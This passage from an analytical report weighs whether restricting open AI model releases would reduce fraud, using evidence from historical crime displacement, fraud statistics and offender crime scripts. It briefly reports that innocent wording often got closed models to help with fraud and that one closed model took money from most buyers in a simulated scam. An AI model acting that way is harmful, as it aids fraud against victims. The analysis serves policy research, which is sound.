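During the debate, some people had feared that forgers would turn to robbery. Other thefts declined in 1972 and 1973 but rose again in the next two years, and drug abuse in Stockholm followed the same pattern. Since these totals could not show whether forgers had switched to other crimes, Knutsson and Kuhlhorn followed individuals. They compared people caught for cheque forgery in Stockholm in 1970 with forgers from 1975 and with people sentenced for theft and similar crimes in both years. Courts convicted none of the 1970 forgers of robbery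 in the two years after their original crime, and the researchers found no systematic move to other crimes. Among people with the most serious records, the 1970 forgers reoffended less over three years than the other groups.

Part of that follow-up came before the new rules, and criminal records contain only the crimes for which someone was caught. The forgers could also have stolen larger amounts without committing more crimes. Still, Knutsson and Kuhlhorn's explanation is plausible. More than half of the forgers also stole in other ways, and cheque fraud was extra income they took while it was easy.

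Fraud with credit cards and charge accounts began to appear in the late 1970s. In 2023 criminals took 1.2 billion kronor through digital fraud in Sweden, twice as much as in 2021, according to Fortune's *Why going cashless has turned Sweden from one of the safest countries* (2024). Sweden's success against one method of fraud gave it no lasting protection against the next, though it is hard to attribute these later frauds to displacement from cheques, since each arrived with a new way of paying.

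### Websites that sell denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. A booter is a website that sells these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, and its customers need almost no technical skill. Some customers are teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or push a rival out of a game.

In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 booter websites. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found that attacks fell only temporarily. One booter soon resumed under a new web address.

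A larger campaign followed in two waves. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured its effects with four counts of attacks. Two came from decoy servers that attackers try to misuse, one from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and one from the totals that booters advertise on their sites. For each count, a regression estimated the expected number of attacks per week from the trend and the time of year, and how far the actual number fell short after each wave. Some of the researchers had worked with the police on the campaign, which gave them unusually good data, including data on visits to the seized sites.

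| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses seized | 49 | 13 |
| Booters affected | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No clear change |

Even the 20–40% drop may not be entirely due to the seizures, because attacks often fall around Christmas. Two of the four counts also showed a significant dip at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the drop as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

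The sites that came back attracted 80–90% fewer visits than before, yet the number of attacks recovered, probably because customers had found new booters or other ways to attack. About a quarter of the internet addresses that connected to seized sites connected to more than one of them, so many customers already knew of alternatives. Two large booters, which claimed more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

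Some effects lasted longer. Of the booters seized in the first wave, 23 never returned, and a major directory of booters closed soon afterwards. Forum members became less likely to describe booters as legal and more worried about arrest. Vu and colleagues argue that it would be a gain in itself if only skilled people could carry out such attacks.

Police have had to keep seizing web addresses. In April 2026 more than 20 countries joined an operation that seized over 50 of them, and in September the US Justice Department seized the DDoS platform NightmareStresser. Greig (2026) reports in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* that the department had already seized another address linked to the platform in 2022.

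### How criminologists measure displacement

Offenders can respond to a restriction by changing the place, time, target, method or type of crime. A restriction can also reduce crime beyond its direct targets, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. For example, a burglar who does not know which houses have new locks may avoid the whole street, including the houses with old locks.

To measure either effect, researchers usually count crimes before and after a measure in the area that received it, in a neighbouring area where offenders might go, and in a comparison area that the measure should not affect. One way to combine the counts is the weighted displacement quotient:

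WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

where

- A is the number of crimes in the treated area,
- B is the number in the neighbouring area,
- C is the number in the comparison area,
- 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the measure.

Dividing by C removes changes that would have happened anyway. If crime fell in the treated area, a positive quotient suggests a diffusion of benefits. A quotient between 0 and −1 suggests that some crime moved, but less than the measure prevented. A quotient below −1 suggests that the measure made things worse.

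The same calculation can apply to tools instead of places. Suppose the police close a service that sells fake bank websites. Frauds that use its sites fall from 100 a month to 40, frauds that use other fake bank sites rise from 200 to 230, and an unrelated type of fraud stays at 1,000. The quotient is (0.23 − 0.20) ÷ (0.04 − 0.10), or −0.5, so half of the reduction was offset by frauds using other sites. Researchers who did not know about those sites would credit the closure with preventing 60 frauds a month instead of 30.

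*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, of which 102 had looked for displacement or diffusion, often in several ways. The table uses the figures in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

| What the offender might change | Times researchers checked | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
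|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| Total | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

In 13 studies with enough data to compare the two, the crime that moved to other places tended to be less than the crime prevented. Later reviews also found that this displacement is not the rule. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) called displacement "far from inevitable" when police concentrate on particular places. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which covers 43 studies of larger areas, also found it uncommon.

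This evidence is less reassuring about restricting AI models. Displacement and diffusion were about equally common overall only because of the results for place. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared 84 times (28%) and diffusion 52 times (17%). A fraudster who loses a model would most likely change method, and researchers checked for that only 49 times. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* also cautions that many of the studies were too weak to support confident conclusions.

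The conditions that make displacement likely fit fraud well. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, offenders are more likely to switch if they want money, if the alternative uses skills they already have, and if it is close at hand. Someone who has written to victims with one chatbot can use another in the same way, and can easily reach it online. The Center adds that offenders may move to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud, so some older evaluations could have missed a move into it.

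Prevention can work even when offenders change their methods. After one scheme blocked access to the backs of houses, burglars gradually turned to front doors and other ways in, but burglary in the area still fell substantially, presumably because the front door was a worse option for them. The equivalent question for fraud is how much worse the next best tool is than an open model.

### Why some restrictions held

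The phone and cheque measures had lasting effects, but the booter seizures mostly did not. Four conditions seem to explain much of the difference, and model weights only partly meet them.

| Condition | Cloned phones | Swedish cheques | Booters | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers or gatekeepers | Phone companies | Banks and retailers, under one agreement | No, a new site can open within hours | Few developers of new models, countless holders of copies |
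| Offenders can't copy the goods | They could, but networks refused the copies | Mostly, since they had to steal chequebooks | They could move a site to a new address | They can copy weights without limit |
| No close substitute | Little sign of one | No systematic switch | Other booters | Closed models, older open models, hired labour |
| Continuing enforcement | Run by the networks | Part of each payment | Repeated seizures | Every capable developer has to hold back |

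Few organisations can train a leading model, which makes the supply of models the most promising place to apply a release restriction, but the restriction fails if even one of them publishes its model. Suppose ten developers could each produce a comparable model, and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that none does is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. With only two such developers, it would be 64%. The Swedish agreement was among a few national organisations that the police could bring together. Competition between countries makes a similar agreement among model developers much harder to reach.

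The clearest difference between booters and open models is that people can copy the models. A booter needs a working address, servers and a way to take payment, so the police always have something to seize, even if its owner soon replaces it. A downloaded model needs only a computer, and removing the official copy leaves the others in place, as the withdrawal of VibeVoice illustrated.

The cheque and phone cases avoid the copying problem because someone else had to accept the fake, whereas a model's weights will run without anyone's acceptance. A fraudster's output must eventually pass through email providers, phone networks and banks, though, and measures there resemble the Swedish rules more than a release restriction does. Payment was a weak point for booters too. When PayPal closed accounts linked to them, the booters' revenue dropped significantly, as Vu and colleagues note. Only 11%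 of the customers who had paid one large booter through PayPal switched to Bitcoin.

Offenders have many substitutes for producing written messages and fewer for live face-swaps. A release restriction has an enforcement advantage over seizures, because a developer that keeps its weights private does not have to pursue anyone unless the weights leak. Withholding a new model also differs from all three historical cases, which took away something offenders were already using. Booter operators could rebuild their sites quickly because they had the software, the customers and the experience, whereas offenders have no copy of an unpublished model and no business built around it. The recovery of the booter market is therefore weaker evidence against withholding a new model than against trying to recall an old one.

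### Offenders left with ageing models

Even if old models stay in circulation, supporters of restriction can argue that halting new releases would hurt fraudsters over time, because the old models would stay the same while filters and identity checks improve and the public grows more suspicious. Some criminal tools do lose value without upkeep. Customers of crypters, which disguise malicious software from antivirus programs, pay for continuous maintenance, according to *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026).

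How much a restriction would reduce fraud depends on how fast an old model loses its value and how long all developers hold back new ones. Suppose that each year without a new open model cuts the income of fraudsters who rely on open models by a further 10%, compared with what they would earn with an up-to-date one. If a restriction delays the next comparable open model by six months, they would be earning about 5% less by the end of the delay. If they account for 10% of all fraud income, the share of fraud income prevented (D) would reach 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. After three years without a new open model, their loss would be 27% and D would be 2.7%. These invented figures also assume that the fraudsters cannot do better with a closed model, and D would be smaller if they could.

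A loss of 10% a year seems too high for text. A model that writes a convincing message from a landlord today will still be able to in three years, and its owner can give it new information or train it further on recent messages. Filters that judge the wording of emails have so far done poorly against both old and new text. An old model would be a greater handicap for an agent that has to operate several websites, especially if the sites keep changing or get better at spotting automated accounts.

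Synthetic video tools probably become outdated fastest, because banks and lenders can update their identity checks in response to known face-swapping tools. A fraudster whose program passes this year's check may need a better one next year. Withholding new face-swapping models could therefore matter if the checks keep improving and vendors such as Haotian cannot improve their software just as quickly.

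## What fraud victim statistics can show about AI

If restricting open models reduced fraud, the fall in victims' losses should eventually appear in the figures that police, regulators and statisticians publish. Those figures show steep increases in reported losses, but they contain little information about how much AI contributed and none about which models fraudsters used. A 2% fall in fraud income, as in the invented example in the opening section, would be too small to distinguish from normal year-to-year changes.

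### Who counts fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where anyone can report online crime. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, runs a similar database, which it summarises in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Crime Survey for England and Wales, in which interviewers ask people about crimes they experienced in the past year, whether or not they told the police. The City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally, published an assessment of victims' reports in 2026. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, passes on fraud reports from its members. The ONS's *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026) gives the totals.

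| Source | Latest figures | Whom it covers | Main gaps | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 2025: 1,008,597 complaints, $20.9 billion | People and businesses that complain to IC3 | Everyone who does not complain | Labelled if a complaint refers to AI |
| FTC | 2025: 3 million fraud reports, $15.9 billion | Consumers who report to the FTC or one of nearly 180 other sources | Most victims | No count in the statement to Congress |
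| Crime Survey (ONS) | Year to June 2026: 4.5 million frauds | A sample of people aged 16 and over in households | Businesses, care homes, student halls, tourists | No count in the detailed fraud results |
| UK Finance | Year to March 2025: 545,023 reports | Members' cases | Non-members, and cases that members do not pass on | No count in the totals |
| City of London Police | Year to March 2026: 956 reports involving AI, £9.6 million | Victims who report fraud | Victims who stay silent or do not notice AI | Counted if the victim identifies it |

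The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a local consumer organisation. Allowing for unreported losses, it estimates that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the losses they reported.

Adding the two American totals would count some reports twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from IC3. *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony from Congress's auditors, reports that federal agencies have no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of how many there are.

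The Crime Survey includes unreported crime, but it mostly measures a different kind of fraud. In the year to March 2025, victims had no contact with the offender in 79% of incidents. Most of these frauds involved bank accounts or cards, where a persuasive message may have played no part. Of the victims who lost money, 70% lost less than £250 and only 1% lost £10,000 or more. The average loss in the FBI's figures is $20,699, and the FTC attributes the rise in its total largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Losing life savings to romance-baiting therefore has a much larger effect on the American totals than on the British survey.

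The British sources differ on whether fraud rose or fell. In the year to March 2025, the survey's estimate rose by 31% to 4.2 million frauds, while reports to Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, fell by 4% and those from UK Finance fell by 2%. The ONS warns that these reports are a poor guide to trends, because many victims do not come forward and the industry bodies' membership changes.

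### How AI gets into the figures

The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints "AI Related" in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. The label means only that the reported information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so it can include frauds in which the offender used no AI.

One source of error is fake AI products. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the labelled losses, or 71%. A victim who put money into a non-existent AI trading program would naturally mention AI, even if the offender wrote every message by hand. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) found that 17% of cryptocurrency scams with active websites claimed to sell AI products. TRM Labs sells cryptocurrency tracing services to investigators, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

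Victims also use AI. TRM Labs found that references to AI in scam reports had risen about 25-fold since 2022, but attributed only about half of the increase to scams in which AI was part of the attack or the bait. The rest came from people who had asked a chatbot such as ChatGPT about a scam they had already encountered. Mentions of AI in scam reports will therefore increase as chatbots become more popular, even if fraudsters don't change their methods.

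The City of London Police count only reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor. These rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Many of the victims described videos in which a public figure appeared to recommend an investment. Action Fraud received about 299,000 reports in 2024–25, so fewer than one in 1,000 mentioned AI. The share of FBI reports that mentioned AI in 2025 was more than 30 times as high. This gap probably owes more to differences in how the two bodies collect and label reports, and in the crimes they cover, than to differences in how often fraudsters use AI.

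### Why victims cannot name the model

A fluent message looks the same to a victim whether a person or a model wrote it. Fraudsters can also use AI where victims can't see it, to choose targets, translate replies or summarise a long conversation for whoever works the next shift.

Identifying a particular model is harder still, since the detectors that spot AI-written emails cannot determine whether an open or a closed model wrote them. Fraudsters may not know which model they used either, if software like the compounds' translation tools can send a message to any of several models.

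None of these sources therefore gives the share of fraud income earned with open models (*a* in the formula D = a × u). The FBI's 4.3% is not an upper limit, because it leaves out some frauds that used AI as well as including some that did not. Suppose that fraudsters used AI in half of the losses labelled as AI-related, and that victims mention AI in one in five of the losses where fraudsters used it. The true share of losses involving AI would be 4.3% × 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or about 11%. If victims mention it in only one in 20, the share would be about 43%. If fraudsters earned a tenth of that income with open models, *a* would be about 1% in the first case and 4% in the second. These rates are invented, but the published data cannot rule out either case.

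Correcting for unreported fraud does not solve this. The Consumer Federation of America multiplies reported losses by 7.1 to account for victims who don't report, which puts total American losses at $148.2 billion. The same multiplier raises the FBI's AI-labelled losses to $6.3 billion, which is still 4.3% of the total.

### Attempts to link AI to rising fraud

Comparing fraud before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a simple but unreliable way to estimate AI's effect, as the FBI's totals show. Hughes and colleagues cite one such comparison.

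| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Trends in fraud losses don't show whether generative AI increased or reduced fraud, because much else changed in the same years. Average losses in 2023–2025 were 2.3 times those in 2020–2022, but losses grew faster before ChatGPT than after it, so the two comparisons suggest opposite effects. More than half of the 2025 losses involved cryptocurrency. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) compares 2025 with 2020, and the growth it reports also began before ChatGPT.

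Reported scam losses in Australia fell by 13.1% from 2022 to 2023, according to Bagdoyan's testimony. The Australian government credits its National Anti-Scam Centre, which brings together the government, police and industry. If it is right, organised prevention outweighed any losses that generative AI added in its first year. But a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the centre caused the fall, just as it would be weak evidence that ChatGPT caused a rise elsewhere.

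Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. Reports of romance fraud to the British police rose by 29% in 2025, but the police attributed part of the increase to victims' growing awareness and confidence, according to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* (2026). The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) mentions 70 data sources that joined its database in 2025. In Britain, a new service called Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, partway through the year in which reports involving AI rose fivefold. A different form, a new question or the publicity that AI scams now receive could account for some of that rise.

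*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) analyses 167 documented cases of fraud with AI or deepfakes from around the world between 2019 and 2025. It found a sharp increase after 2022 and a shift from companies towards individuals as victims. The collection is useful for describing the methods that came to light, but the FBI labelled more than 130 times as many complaints as AI-related in 2025 alone. A case enters a collection like this only if someone recognises the AI and writes about it, and both probably became more common after 2022. The study also presents China as evidence that regulation can reduce exposure to such fraud, but the same pattern could appear if fewer cases became public there.

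Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, claims that scams linked to AI earn 4.5 times as much per operation as others. That gap could arise even if AI added nothing, because larger groups are more likely to buy AI tools. For example, large groups might earn $1 million each and small ones $100,000, with or without AI. If 75% of the AI-linked groups were large, they would average $775,000. If only 8% of the others were large, they would average $172,000, and the ratio would be about 4.5. A fairer test would follow the same groups before and after they started using AI, and compare them with groups of similar size that did not use it.

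Such totals can be unstable. In TRM Labs' data, losses from AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but the company cautions that this increase reflects a very small base and one exceptionally large report.

The UK government's National Assessment Centre (2026) considers it likely that the threat from fraud grew between 2023 and 2025, and also finds that criminals increasingly use generative AI. However, their use of AI may explain little of the growth in the threat.

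### Whether a 2% fall would be visible

If a release restriction had taken effect at the start of 2025 and prevented 2% of the losses reported to the FBI, victims would have reported $20.5 billion instead of $20.9 billion, and losses would have grown by 23% instead of 26%. Losses grew by 21% and 33% in the two previous years, so 23% would have looked normal.

Annual growth in fraud losses averaged about 27% from 2023 to 2025, with a standard deviation (how far the yearly figures typically lie from their average) of about 6 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, a change is hard to explain by chance when it is at least two standard deviations, here 12 points. For its effect to be that large, the restriction would have had to cut growth from 27% to 15%, which means preventing about 9% of losses.

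An effect that large is hard to achieve. If fraudsters earned 10% of all fraud income with open models, a restriction would have to eliminate 90% of that income. If they earned 5%, the effect would be too small to detect even if the restriction worked perfectly and they had no alternative. Three years is also a very short record. If we include 2021 and 2022, the standard deviation is about 18 points, and a restriction would have to prevent about a quarter of all losses to be detectable.

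Waiting for more data may not help. A restriction that reduced losses by 2% once would lower growth only in its first year, and the swings of later years would come on top. Suppose instead that it reduced losses by a further 2% every year, compared with the earlier trend, so that average growth was 2.5 points lower. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years. For 2.5 points to be twice that uncertainty, the number of years would have to be

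(2 × 6 ÷ 2.5)² ≈ 23

By then the restriction would have reduced annual losses by more than a third. Even this calculation assumes that we know the earlier average exactly and that nothing else changes for 23 years.

An effect concentrated in one type of fraud would be easier to see in the losses for that type. A 2% fall in the FBI's total for 2025 would be $418 million, which is 45% of romance fraud losses. If the whole fall were in romance fraud, analysts would probably notice it, even though the annual rise in those losses varied from 3% in 2024 to 38% in 2025. But the FBI assigns each complaint only one type of crime, so many victims of romance-baiting probably appear under investment fraud, where $418 million is less than 5% of losses.

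### Designs that could detect a smaller effect

Researchers could reduce the background variation by comparing groups that differ mainly in their access to a model. If this lowered the standard deviation from 6 points to 1.25, one year of data would be enough to detect a difference of 2.5 points.

One such comparison could use language, because open models often write well in English before they do in smaller languages. Researchers could compare countries whose language an open model had just begun to write fluently with similar countries whose language it still wrote badly. If reported romance losses rose by 30% in the first group and 24% in the second, the 6-point difference would be an estimate of the model's effect, since influences that affected both groups equally would cancel out. To isolate the effect of openness, the study would need languages that closed models already wrote well,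 so that only the open alternative was new.

Differences in access between countries are less useful, because offenders can work from anywhere. Nearly all the compound insiders who described using ChatGPT reached it through a VPN. Comparing victims by language is better, but there are few suitable countries, and criminal groups may enter a new market for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a new supply of money mules.

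Service outages would provide a quicker test. When a closed chatbot fails for a few hours, every fraudster who relies on it loses access at once, and the timing is unrelated to fraud. Email providers, phone companies and dating sites could check whether scam messages fell during those hours. Victims' reports would not work for this test because romance-baiting takes weeks and people often report it much later.

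A clear fall during an outage would mean that many fraudsters depended on the service and had no substitute ready. It would not show whether they would find another tool over several months. An outage doesn't affect models running on people's own computers, so this method can reveal dependence on closed models and company-hosted open models, but not on local copies. OpenAI's retirement of its Davinci models in January 2024 permanently shut down several criminal chatbots. It would have been a longer version of the same test if anyone had measured the chatbot customers' messages before and after.

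Prices of illicit services, which Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking, would add evidence that does not depend on victims at all.

Bank records could show which steps of a fraud change, if any. Banks know the date, amount and destination of each payment, and they probably learn of many frauds that victims never report to the police. In the Crime Survey, victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of the 3 million frauds that involved a loss. If banks also recorded how the offender found the customer, whom the offender impersonated, how long they were in contact and whether the money left the receiving account, researchers could follow each step of the crime script separately.

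If the average time romance scammers took to obtain a first payment fell from 60 days to 40 after the release of a new open model, that would suggest they were persuading victims faster. If the number of payments rose but the time stayed the same, the scammers would probably be contacting more people.

Such records would also show what limits the size of a fraud. Hughes and colleagues draw on a model in which a new form of cybercrime grows until it meets a bottleneck or saturates its market. If the bottleneck is a shortage of accounts for receiving money, better messages would persuade more victims than the fraudsters could collect from, and total losses might hardly change.

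Banks still could not tell which model an offender used, but the police could if they recorded the downloaded models and chatbot accounts on the computers they seize in fraud cases, along with what each group had earned. If they recorded 200 groups and 5% had used an open model, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. That would be far better than any present estimate of *a*. However, the police catch some kinds of fraudster more often than others, and those who run models privately to avoid attention may be among the hardest to catch.

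## Where restricting model access would and would not add friction

Victim statistics cannot isolate the effect of open models, so the next best approach is to check, at each step of the crime script, what offenders find hard to get and whether a model supplies it. Open models mostly supply words, voices and faces, nearly all of which offenders can get from other sources. Bank accounts that can receive stolen money are harder to replace, and offenders need them at the end of the script, where models help least.

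### The six steps compared

| Step | What is scarce | What an open model replaces | Next best option | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Trusted partners, phone lines, accounts that platforms have not banned | Time spent on scripts, translation and advertisements | Closed chatbots, copied scripts, ready-made kits | Moderate: interviews and forum posts agree, but most predate 2026 |
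| Finding targets | Channels that filters do not block | Research on each person | Closed models, bought contact lists, mass messages | Moderate: one large trial used open models, but none compared them properly with closed ones |
| False identity | A particular person's likeness, and the skill to fake it live | Photographs, cloned voices, face-swaps | Paid cloning sites, vendors such as Haotian, a human mimic | Weak: product tests and a few police cases |
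| Contact and persuasion | Patient workers | Much of the chatting | Closed models, hired or trafficked workers | Strong that substitutes exist, weak on how many more victims an AI agent would win |
| Payment | Victims with money, banks that let the payment through | Little beyond forged documents and coaching messages | Senior scammers, who already handle this step | Moderate: interviews, and a British evaluation with no comparison group |
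| Cash-out | Accounts that can receive money and pass it on | Almost nothing | Cryptocurrency, cash, more mules | Moderate: interviews, forum posts and older studies of related crimes |

The cases are most consistent about the end of the script, where offenders take the money and AI appears to play little part. Scam-compound insiders considered this step too important to leave to software, and members of criminal forums hardly mentioned AI when they discussed cash-out. Across the cases, offenders who wanted help with writing usually got it from closed models.

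The evidence conflicts on whether closed models will carry out a scam. None finished the simulated romance scam, but in Squire's furniture sale one closed model took money from three quarters of its buyers. Workers in scam compounds used ChatGPT every day. The most likely explanation is that the compounds needed it only to write the next message, while a person ran the accounts and asked for the money, whereas the romance agents had to do the whole job. Losing open models would therefore hurt offenders more as they hand over more of the work to models.

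On the quality of open models, the simulations from late 2026 deserve more weight than forum members' older complaints.

Safeguards probably hold back novice hackers more than novice fraudsters. They frustrated many forum members, most of whom wanted working code, but in the UK test innocent wording was often enough to get help with a fraud.

### Mules and banks as bottlenecks

Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, argue that the supply of mules, not the supply of stolen passwords, limits online bank fraud. Their figures are mostly from 2007 to 2010 and concern the United States, where federal rules make banks refund nearly all the money a thief takes with a stolen password. Banks there can also reverse a domestic transfer once they discover the fraud. The thief therefore needs a mule to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one.

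Suppose a thief moves $100 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 and wires $90 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $100 and takes back the payment to the mule. The thief has in effect stolen $90 from the mule, or from the mule's bank if the mule cannot repay.

Phishers' choice of targets supports the argument. Each of the four largest American investment firms managed at least $850 billion, but together they attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks in 2007. PayPal handled $12 billion in payments that year and was the target of 40% of phishing sites, although it offered customers a stronger login than Fidelity, one of the four. PayPal was built to let strangers send money to each other, whereas savers rarely move money out of an investment account.

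Stolen passwords also sold for about 5% or less of the money in the account, as one would expect if thieves had far more passwords than money mules. This evidence is weaker, because Florêncio and Herley had earlier attributed the low prices to the number of sellers who cheat their customers.

They conclude that a small fall in the number of stolen accounts would not reduce fraud at all while mules remain the limit. The same reasoning applies to persuasion. Let P be the amount that victims are willing to send in a week and M the amount that the offenders' accounts can take in before banks freeze them. The offenders' income is then

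income = the smaller of P and M

As an invented example, suppose a gang persuades victims to send £100,000 a week but has only 20 mule accounts, which can each take £3,000 a week, so it collects £60,000. If losing an open model makes its messages 20% less effective, P, the amount victims are persuaded to send, falls to £80,000 and the gang still collects £60,000. If banks instead close five of its accounts, it collects £45,000, a quarter less. For a gang whose accounts would still limit its takings after it lost open models, u, the proportional fall in takings from that loss, is zero.

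The argument is weaker when victims make the payment themselves. The bank may then have no duty to refund them, and they can send cryptocurrency or hand over cash, neither of which needs a mule's bank account. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026. The police also reported a continuing trend of victims depositing cash or handing over valuables in person.

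The supply of mules isn't fixed either. Leclerc and Morgenthaler cite a Europol report from 2021 that incidents of money muling had grown 4.5-fold since 2020. Recruiters find mules through schools, social media and job advertisements, and a chatbot can easily write the advertisements. So cash-out probably limits many gangs at any given moment, but that limit can rise over a few years.

A study of spam provides firmer evidence because its researchers could observe what happened when someone tried to disrupt payments. Around 2010, spammers advertised websites that sold counterfeit drugs, luxury goods and software and took card payments. Many customers received something, so this was not always fraud against the buyer, but the sellers, like fraudsters, had to collect money from strangers. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) cite their earlier finding that three banks handled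 the payments for over 95% of the spam in their sample.

A seller could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but arranging a new bank could take weeks. The seller might also lose hundreds of thousands of dollars, since payment processors commonly withheld 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines.

Brand owners then began to buy goods from these sites. Card networks traced which bank had taken each payment and pressed it to act by threatening fines. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales programmes for two years and found that a persistent campaign ended most card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful campaigns against online pharmacies had weaker results. Some programmes closed, some turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and fewer orders went through. The surviving programmes developed countermeasures, so the payment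 step limited sales only while the pressure continued.

### Three rough estimates

The formula D = a × u gives the share of all fraud income that a restriction would prevent, where a is the share earned with open models. It is easier to apply to one kind of offender at a time. Let s be that kind's share of all fraud income, and let a and u describe only that kind. Its contribution is then

D = s × a × u

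The table covers a scam compound, a lone newcomer and a crew that uses cloned voices. It overstates the effect of a release restriction because it assumes that every open model disappears at once, which no restriction could achieve.

| | Compound | Lone newcomer | Cloned-voice crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own income earned with open models (a) | 1–20% | 2–20% | 10–80% |
| Fall in that income without them (u) | 2–13% | 5–100% | 2–50% |
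| Share of own income prevented (a × u) | 0.02–2.6% | 0.1–20% | 0.2–40% |
| Share of all fraud income (s) | 20–50% | 1–5% | 0.17–1.7% |
| Share of all fraud income prevented (D) | 0.004–1.3% | 0.001–1% | 0.0003–0.7% |
| Whether a or u matters more | a | u | u |

Two of the inputs come from data. The 13% is the fall in payments when Squire's furniture seller switched from DeepSeek to GPT. The 0.17% is the share of losses reported to the FBI in 2025 that came from distress calls with cloned voices and from business email compromise involving AI. Everything else is an assumption, for these reasons:

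- Compound, a: the low figure reflects that all the insiders who answered questions about AI used ChatGPT. The high one allows for face-swapping software that may contain open code.
- Compound, u: the low figure assumes that a closed model writes almost equally good messages.
- Newcomer, a: forum members mostly used commercial chatbots, and many lacked the hardware or skill to run their own model.
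- Newcomer, u: at the low end the newcomer goes back to copied scripts with little loss. At the high end every newcomer gives up.
- Voice crew, a: free cloning models are plentiful, but so are cheap paid services.
- Voice crew, u: the low figure assumes that a tick-box remains the only barrier at many services. The high one assumes that most services check consent properly and few vendors fill the gap.
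- Shares of all fraud income: those for compounds and newcomers are guesses. The high figure for voice crews is ten times the recorded one, to allow for victims who never notice a clone.

The factor with the wider range has more influence on the result. For the compound, a varies 20-fold and u only 6.5-fold, so the main uncertainty is how much compounds use open models. For the newcomer, u varies 20-fold, and the result depends on how many would give up. For the voice crew, u varies 25-fold, mostly depending on what paid services do. If those services keep accepting a tick-box, withholding open voice models would achieve almost nothing, but if they introduce strict checks, it could prevent a large part of a small category of fraud.

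The three high figures for D add up to about 3% of all fraud income, and a fall of that size could not be distinguished from normal variation in the annual statistics. The sum leaves out other offenders, such as established phishing gangs, for whom u is probably close to zero as long as they need only text.

The range for compounds reflects how they seemed to work up to early 2026, and it could become much too low. If police raids pushed compounds to automate until half of their income came from open-model agents, and closed models refused enough of that work to cut that income by 30%, restriction would prevent 15% of the compounds' income. That would be up to 7.5% of all fraud income if compounds earned half of it. The case for restriction depends much more on whether this happens than on anything observed so far. Even then, withholding new models would have this effect only if the open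 models already in circulation could not do the work.

### Higher costs without lower takings

The estimates concern what victims pay, not what a restriction costs the offender. How much that cost matters depends on the offender's margins.

A hypothetical scam compound collects £1 million a month. Without open models, it would spend an extra £7,000 a month, or 0.7% of its takings, on a closed service and on replacing banned accounts. It would still be profitable and keep operating, so victims would lose as much as before. But the closed provider would keep logs, which may later help investigators.

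A newcomer to fraud who earns £600 for 60 hours of work makes £10 an hour. If, without an open model, he has to pay £20 for a subscription and spend ten more hours looking for wording that the closed model accepts, he makes about £8.30 an hour. He is then better off quitting if an honest job pays £9 an hour, which saves his victims £600, but if it pays £8 he carries on and they lose as much as before.

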